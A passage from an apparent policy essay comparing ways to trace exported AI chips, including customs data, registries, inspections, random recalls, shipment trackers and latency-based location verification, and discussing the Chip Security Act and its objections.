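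Malaysia's imports in early 2025 show why a surge can be weak evidence. The increase had possible innocent explanations, and nobody could subtract what the country's data centres needed, because no agreement required anyone to declare them. Subtraction would work better under a treaty that required declarations, but it could still miss a lot. Suppose a country's declared sites needed 5,000 servers. If it imported 15,000, the difference would be hard to explain innocently. If it imported 6,250, the extra 1,250 could be spares or early deliveries for a new building, but they would be enough for a large cluster.

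Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent Blue Lantern, a State Department programme that checks the buyers of American arms before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. It is a precedent for investigating individual sales rather than for spotting unusual totals in trade statistics. Checks after delivery can also fail, as the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case illustrates.

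Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a country could evade customs analysis by making its own chips or using older ones. They also expect that components for permitted projects will be difficult to tell from components for forbidden ones. They would therefore combine customs data with inspections of chip factories and, if it becomes available, automatic tracking of the chips' locations. Customs data could also help follow up other clues, such as unexplained electricity use, they suggest. This last use is closer to what investigators did in the nuclear cases, where they usually had a name or a place before they searched trade records.

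### What comes from the technology and what from the law

| Feature | Centrifuge parts | AI chips | Which is easier to trace? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Six to 59 for each listed dual-use item | One company at some steps | Chips | Technology |
| Recognising the goods | Often takes a specialist | Model number is usually enough | Chips | Technology |
| Purchases needed | Many kinds of part from many suppliers | A few orders for similar servers | Centrifuge parts | Technology |
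| Time from delivery to use | Often years | Weeks or months | Centrifuge parts | Technology |
| Use from another country | Product must be shipped | Possible over the internet | Centrifuge parts | Technology, though law decides whether anyone must report the user |
| Resale in the destination country | Rare | Open and legal in China | Centrifuge parts | Law |
| Duty to declare the final site | Most buyers had accepted one | None by treaty | Centrifuge parts | Law |
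| Domestic production | No customs record | No customs record | Neither | Technology and government policy |

Governments can change some of the legal features quickly, as the United States did when it extended licensing to Malaysian-owned buyers in November 2026. A treaty requirement to declare clusters would take much longer to negotiate, and China would have to agree to it.

No law can make a server take three years to install or guarantee that chips will always come from so few factories. Export controls may even cause production to spread sooner. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that American controls encourage other countries to build a supply chain without American technology. Beijing is also discouraging imports by requiring Chinese companies to get approval even for the Nvidia chips that the United States allows, as 劉 (2026) reports in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*. For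 now, this requirement creates another official record of each legal import, but if it leads companies to buy from Huawei instead, there will be no import to record.

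## What would make AI chips easier to trace?

Most proposals for tracing AI chips aim to provide a way to check, months after a sale, that a particular machine is still where its buyer said it would be. Trade records don't provide a way to do this. The proposals concern American-designed chips sold abroad, so they would not help anyone find the chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China.

Avellar and Grunewald looked for measures that the US government could introduce within about a year, and rated how hard each would be to evade and how much access it would need. They relied on their own judgement and did not test the measures. They did not separately rate registries or hidden trackers. The last column follows from how each measure works.

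| Measure | Effectiveness | Access needed | What it mainly watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Firms' sales |
| Closer checks on customers | Medium | Not invasive | Firms, their owners and managers |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Equipment and premises |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Equipment and passing staff |
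| Guided video tour | Medium | Relatively invasive | Equipment and premises |
| Recalling chips at random | High | Relatively invasive | Equipment |
| Timing a chip's replies | High | Not invasive | Equipment |
| Registry of serial numbers | | | Equipment and its owners |
| Trackers hidden in shipments | | | Shipments and whoever handles them |

### Auditing the paperwork

An auditor would pick a random sample of chips and follow each one through its licence, invoice, bill of lading and warehouse receipt to see whether the names and quantities agree. Certification schemes for sustainable commodities already do something similar. The exporter's own staff, BIS or an outside auditor could carry out the audit, and language models could do much of the reading. BIS does not yet accredit outside auditors, so it would first have to set up an accreditation system.

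An audit like this would probably have missed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, because people inside the company allegedly helped make the false papers match. Avellar and Grunewald accept that forgery is a serious weakness. They would use document audits mainly to confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

Closer checks on the customer might have worked better. The exporter would collect the names of the buyer's parent companies, shareholders and executives, then use a commercial service to look for links to restricted companies. But these services can miss an owner who isn't in their databases, and a check before the sale can't show where the servers go afterwards.

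### A registry of chips

A registry would list the serial number and owner of every controlled chip. As a first step, CNAS (2025) suggested that BIS use its existing powers to make companies report each export, re-export and change of ownership. The UN's notification system for Iraq under Resolution 1051 similarly collected reports from both seller and buyer. If a distributor reported selling 100 servers to a Malaysian company that reported owning only 60, BIS would know which 40 serial numbers to ask about.

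Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who argues that AI hardware deserves records at least as good as Amazon's, which show where a parcel is at any moment. But everyone who handles an Amazon parcel wants it to arrive, while a reseller who diverted a server to China would also be the one responsible for reporting the transfer. American officials would need help from foreign governments to check such reports.

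A registry alone would not have exposed the dummies, because their stickers carried the real servers' numbers. It would mainly give inspectors a reliable list to take with them.

Baker considered how governments could verify accounts of chips under a treaty, using nuclear inspections as a model. He separates three ways of cheating: sending chips to undeclared sites, running them there, and tampering with chips at known sites. He roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as governments already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. This assumes that the rules cover only large-scale AI development in data centres and developers cannot get around them by using ordinary consumer chips.

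Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities. A chip registry could start similarly, by covering only new exports to a few countries.

### Looking at the machines

On-site inspectors would compare serial numbers in the racks with those the company had reported. After the Super Micro indictment, Avellar and Grunewald added that inspectors should check the identity of the people showing them around, look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and test whether the equipment works.

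The best test is to switch a machine on and verify its chips' identities using secret keys that the manufacturer built into them. Inspectors could test a random sample of servers. If a fifth of the servers in a warehouse were dummies, testing 20 would give about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the warehouse had too little power, inspectors could test a few machines elsewhere.

Inspections take a lot of staff time and travel, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video is cheaper, and the IAEA already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings. UN inspectors in Iraq also used remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. Where a data centre cannot install fixed cameras, its staff could carry a camera around while an auditor told them which rack to open.

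The main worry is that a company could replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. To make this harder, each camera could sign its footage with its own key and be placed in view of another. On a guided tour, the auditor could ask the staff to hold up a code. These precautions show that the picture is live, but not that the servers are real. An auditor who only read labels over a video link would have made the same mistake as Super Micro's own auditors. Cameras in the rented warehouse recorded men moving the labels, so a permanent feed to BIS might have exposed them if someone had been watching.

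### Asking for a chip back

BIS could instead choose a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip by an established courier to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and return it. The short deadline is meant to make it hard to fetch the chip from another country.

Data centres already have to replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. Recalls would add slightly to that work, and BIS could lend the owner a spare. The government would have to provide secure storage and trained staff at each office, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

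A recall could have exposed the dummy servers quickly. If all the servers in the warehouse were dummies, the buyer could not have produced a working chip from any of them, and keeping a few real servers on hand would not have helped. But a smuggler on good terms with the new owner might get a chip back in time, because the flight from Hong Kong to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. A smuggler might also put the requested number on a different chip. The "high" rating seems generous unless embassy staff can switch the chip on and check its key.

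Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, as one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, explains in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner). Only physical inspections and timing checks met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections and video both fell short on security.

### Trackers in shipments

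Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American officials had secretly put location devices in shipments of advanced chips they considered likely to be diverted.

Unlike a timing check, a tracker works while the servers are switched off in a crate. It might also reveal the address in China where a server ended up, which a recall or a missing reply would not. But officials have to suspect a shipment before they put a tracker in it, and someone may find the device. In the Super Micro case, a logistics company allegedly moved the servers into unmarked boxes, so a tracker in the original packaging would have stayed behind. A tracker inside a server might have reached China, and would have shown officials that the machines in the warehouse were not the ones Super Micro had sold.

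### Timing a chip's replies

Timing checks rely on signals taking longer to travel farther. A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a request is sent, the signal took at most five milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 5 × 200 = 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run straight and the chip takes time to respond.

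Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre. A 10-millisecond reply therefore shows that the chip is not in Hong Kong or mainland China, though it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. Replies to landmarks in other cities would narrow the area. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the method as much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify.

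A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away. With a delay of 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km from the landmark, a range that includes Hong Kong, but congestion could also slow a reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur. The landmark would have to repeat the test and keep the fastest result. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that adding a delay on purpose would not help a smuggler much, because it only enlarges the area where the chip could be, which is itself a reason to investigate.

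Making a distant chip seem closer is harder but may be possible. Signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond through air or hollow fibre, so a cautious operator would take a round trip of 10 milliseconds to mean that the chip is within 1,500 km. A circle of that radius around Singapore still excludes mainland China. The risk is greater if the operator draws a smaller circle based on ordinary internet speeds, because a smuggler could then use a fast private line to make a chip outside the circle appear to be inside it. An attacker who took control of a landmark could also falsify the measurements.

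A smuggler might also extract a chip's key. A computer in Malaysia could then use the key to answer location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen, and its response times would be consistent with a chip in Malaysia. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. The method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

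The dummy servers would never have replied to a timing check, but neither would real servers in storage, so silence alone would not have exposed the scheme in its first weeks. A timing system would need a rule that buyers connect new chips within a certain number of months or accept an inspection. Under that rule, the buyer in Southeast Asia would have had to explain why thousands of servers had never come online.

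Avellar and Grunewald estimate that writing the chip software would cost under $1 million and that running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is only about the price of 50 AI servers. The estimates do not include the cost of investigators to follow up suspicious results.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends timing checks combined with inspections, though it warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. In its more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. However, all the scenarios came from one model, so the large number of them doesn't make the result more reliable if a basic assumption is wrong, such as how often smugglers can defeat the checks.

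The two groups also differ on who should run the system. Avellar and Grunewald would have chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD run the landmarks. CSET prefers an independent operator certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. The independent operator seems the better choice, because a chipmaker could lose a customer as important as Megaspeed was to Nvidia if the system gave an accurate result.

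### What Nvidia has built

Researchers have made a simple timing system work on the H100. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built its own system and demonstrated it privately. Nvidia planned to offer it as an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was in. That month Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

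An honest company could use such software to show regulators that its chips had not moved, but a smuggler would not install it. To catch smugglers, someone has to require the checks and investigate chips that don't respond.

The industry has given mixed accounts of whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about his account. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own software are good evidence that a basic version is possible, but it is less certain whether it would work against a determined smuggler.

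### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

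His approval was the last that the measures needed to go into the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The most prominent measure would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The defence bill had still not passed on 7 December, and *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was urging the Senate to act without delay.

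The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the act as a move from licensing paperwork to trackers on the chips themselves, but under the committee's version the department could choose from several kinds of mechanism, including periodic on-site audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option. If the department accepted attestations alone, the act would add little, since the buyer in the Super Micro case was allegedly willing to sign false statements.

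Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a "periodic" audit need not be a surprise. Rehman has no legal training, but the Super Micro case supports the point, because the men filmed in the warehouse were preparing for an inspection they knew was due the next day. The requirement would apply to chips when companies export, re-export or transfer them, so a server already in a Malaysian data centre might escape it until someone moved or sold it.

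BIS would have to write these rules and follow up on the warnings they produced. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still leave it short of resources. The request is less than the value of the Super Micro servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025. The agency also has outdated technology, and CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) points to staffing shortages and licensing delays.

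David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that the government was increasing its efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). More warnings would help only if he had enough staff to investigate them. That is the main practical argument for requiring companies or accredited auditors to do routine checks while BIS staff handle suspicious cases.

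### Objections

Nvidia has said that its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. One reason for the concern is that Foster's early plans included preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, as well as tracking them, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. If regulators had a switch to disable chips, hackers could use it too.

Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which is weaker than forbidding them. A timing check needs neither, but it does need software that lets the chip answer a message, and that software could contain security flaws like any other. An independent review of the code would help answer this objection.

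Foreign buyers may object to servers that must report regularly to an American company. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports fears that the requirement would drive them away, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. Supporters reply that the companies would prove where their chips are, without the government tracking them directly, and that data centres without an internet connection could use audits instead. These answers may satisfy a commercial cloud company, but perhaps not a government that fears American pressure and can buy from Huawei.

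The privacy risk depends on which chips the rules cover. The location of a server in a commercial data centre reveals little about any individual. But Tom's Hardware describes the bill as also covering high-end gaming chips, which may be in someone's home. Locating a chip to within a circle 1,000 km wide would not identify the house, but the internet address from which the chip replied could narrow the location considerably. Lawmakers could exempt consumer cards or limit how long the operator keeps the addresses. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive method in which neighbouring machines confirm that they are still together, though this would miss a smuggler who moved all of them at once.

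Better tracking would not solve the problem of remote rental either. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

To find out which, auditors would have to look at the cloud company's records. Avellar and Grunewald propose calculating the total computing work each customer receives by multiplying the number of chips, their maximum speed, the share of that speed in use, and the time. For 1,000 chips with a maximum speed of about 10^15 operations a second each, running at 40 per cent of capacity for 30 days, the total is about 10^24 operations. A customer could stay below a limit by dividing its work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share information about their customers, which is much more intrusive than checking which country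 a server is in.
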